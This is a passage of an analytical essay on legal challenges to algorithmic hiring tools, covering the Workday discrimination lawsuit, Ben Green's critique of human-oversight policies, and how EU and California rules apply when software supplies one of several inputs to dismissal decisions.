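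Two later rulings went mostly against Workday. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she held on 22 June that Workday must also face a federal disability claim and claims under California law. She applied the California law to people outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere.

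In September the applicants asked for class status for their race, sex, age and disability claims. Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that they argued the cost and complexity of the case make individual lawsuits unrealistic. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

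Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, which the court hasn't yet ruled on. Workday argues that employers switch on and configure the features, so whether it acted as an agent would have to be decided job by job. It says that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that the software scored them, and that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data disclosed in the case don't include it. It also says the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

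That last comparison resembles the trials that measure influence by withholding the output, but it is much weaker. Employers weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and most applications fail anyway. If 3% of applications ordinarily led to an interview and the software halved that rate for older people, 98.5% of their applications would end in rejection or silence instead of 97%. Hardly any applicant could notice the difference. Comparing selection rates for older and younger people at both kinds of employer would answer the question, but the age data needed to do this are missing.

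Applicants can't supply the missing scores because they don't see whether software ranked them, and Workday and its customers hold the records. A judge could treat the scores' absence as the applicants' failure or as a reason to order more disclosure. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French version of the news report on the filings, cites experts who think there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

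The case matters more because the federal government has withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. Duane Morris partner Jerry Maatman points out in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that President Trump's 2025 executive order turned federal agencies away from disparate impact, while private applicants still use it. If applicants can sue only individually, few will, even though the law hasn't changed.

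### Evidence before use

Workday has publicly responded to the lawsuit by saying that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control, and that human oversight is at the core of the design. An employer sued by a rejected applicant could respond that it relied on a tested product. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, warned about this shifting of responsibility in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

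Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, and he objects to them on two grounds. First, people can't do what the policies expect of them, which is largely what the experiments on hiring found as well. Second, the policies legitimise poor tools, because a promise of oversight makes it acceptable to adopt software that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial. The vendor and the agency can then blame the official who was supposed to oversee the tool.

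The second objection doesn't follow from the first. Reviewers who caught half of a tool's mistakes would do some good, but an employer that bought the tool only because the reviewers reassured it might still be worse off than if it had neither. That oversight rules affect buyers this way is a claim about how institutions behave, and Green supports it mainly with argument and examples.

He proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

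The warehouse company might do a version of this in a short file written before it signs the contract. In the file, the company would explain why it can't read 230 applications itself. It would include evidence that the ranking predicts how supervisors perform, with separate evidence for applicants with foreign diplomas. It would also include the results of a trial in which its own recruiters looked for planted errors. If the recruiters missed most of the errors, the company couldn't list their review as a safeguard.

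The most common objection is cost. Few employers make enough decisions to run a trial that measures influence properly. But the planted-error test needs 80 old applications, which take less than seven hours to review at five minutes each. The vendor could test the ranking once for all its customers, as long as someone checks that the results hold for the employer's kind of job. Evidence goes out of date when the software or the staff changes, so the file would need renewing, much as the Platform Work Directive requires a new evaluation every two years.

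A second reply is that Green demands more of software than of people. Recruiters who sort applications by hand don't have to prove anything first, so an employer might keep a worse method because it required no such proof. Disparate impact law is more even-handed because it applies to interviews as much as to algorithms.

Others defend individual judgment for its own sake. A worker facing dismissal may want somebody who can listen, make an exception and answer for the result, even if that person makes more mistakes than the software. An evidence test based only on error rates would miss this. This is a good argument for hearing the warehouse worker about the jammed conveyor, but it does little to defend a 14-second review, in which nobody exercises any judgment worth protecting. The evidence could also cover whether reviewers exercise judgment, for example by showing how long they take and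 how often they speak to the person concerned.

Green's last step, democratic approval, is hard to transfer to a private employer, which has no electorate. Workers' representatives are the nearest equivalent. Under the Platform Work Directive, they receive detailed information before a platform introduces a system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must also pay for an expert to assist them. They can give an opinion, but the directive doesn't give them the right to reject the system. Job applicants have no representatives.

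### One score among five

Suppose a company considers five things before it ends someone's work: a productivity score from its monitoring software, the annual appraisal, attendance flags, customer complaints and the manager's own opinion. If the software also drafted the appraisal and raised the attendance flags, it supplied three of the five, and the manager's opinion may rest on all three. The table treats the company as a platform when applying the directive's rules and as an ordinary employer when applying the others.

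| Rule | Effect when the software supplied one input of five | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A person must take the decision | Confirm alerts in seconds, or cut the worker's orders and leave the account open |
| California, SB 947 | No duty to corroborate unless the company relied primarily on the output | Count inputs from the same software as separate, or corroborate a score with its own data |
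| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation, unless "on the basis of" means "mainly" | Describe the score as background, or choose a tool that the vendor calls exempt |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Reasons and a review | Let the same employee review the decision, or treat workers as business users |
| Disparate impact | Liability if the input causes an unjustified gap between groups | Collect no data on groups, and rely on people not knowing that software scored them |
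| Green's proposal | Evidence for the tool and the oversight before use | Test reviewers with more time and fewer files than they normally have |

Some of these evasions undermine each other. If a company answers an Article 86 request by calling the score a minor factor, a court hearing a discrimination claim can compare that written answer with the company's logs, which may show that nobody with a low score kept the job. The Platform Work Directive makes the comparison easier, because it lets national courts order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information they consider relevant.
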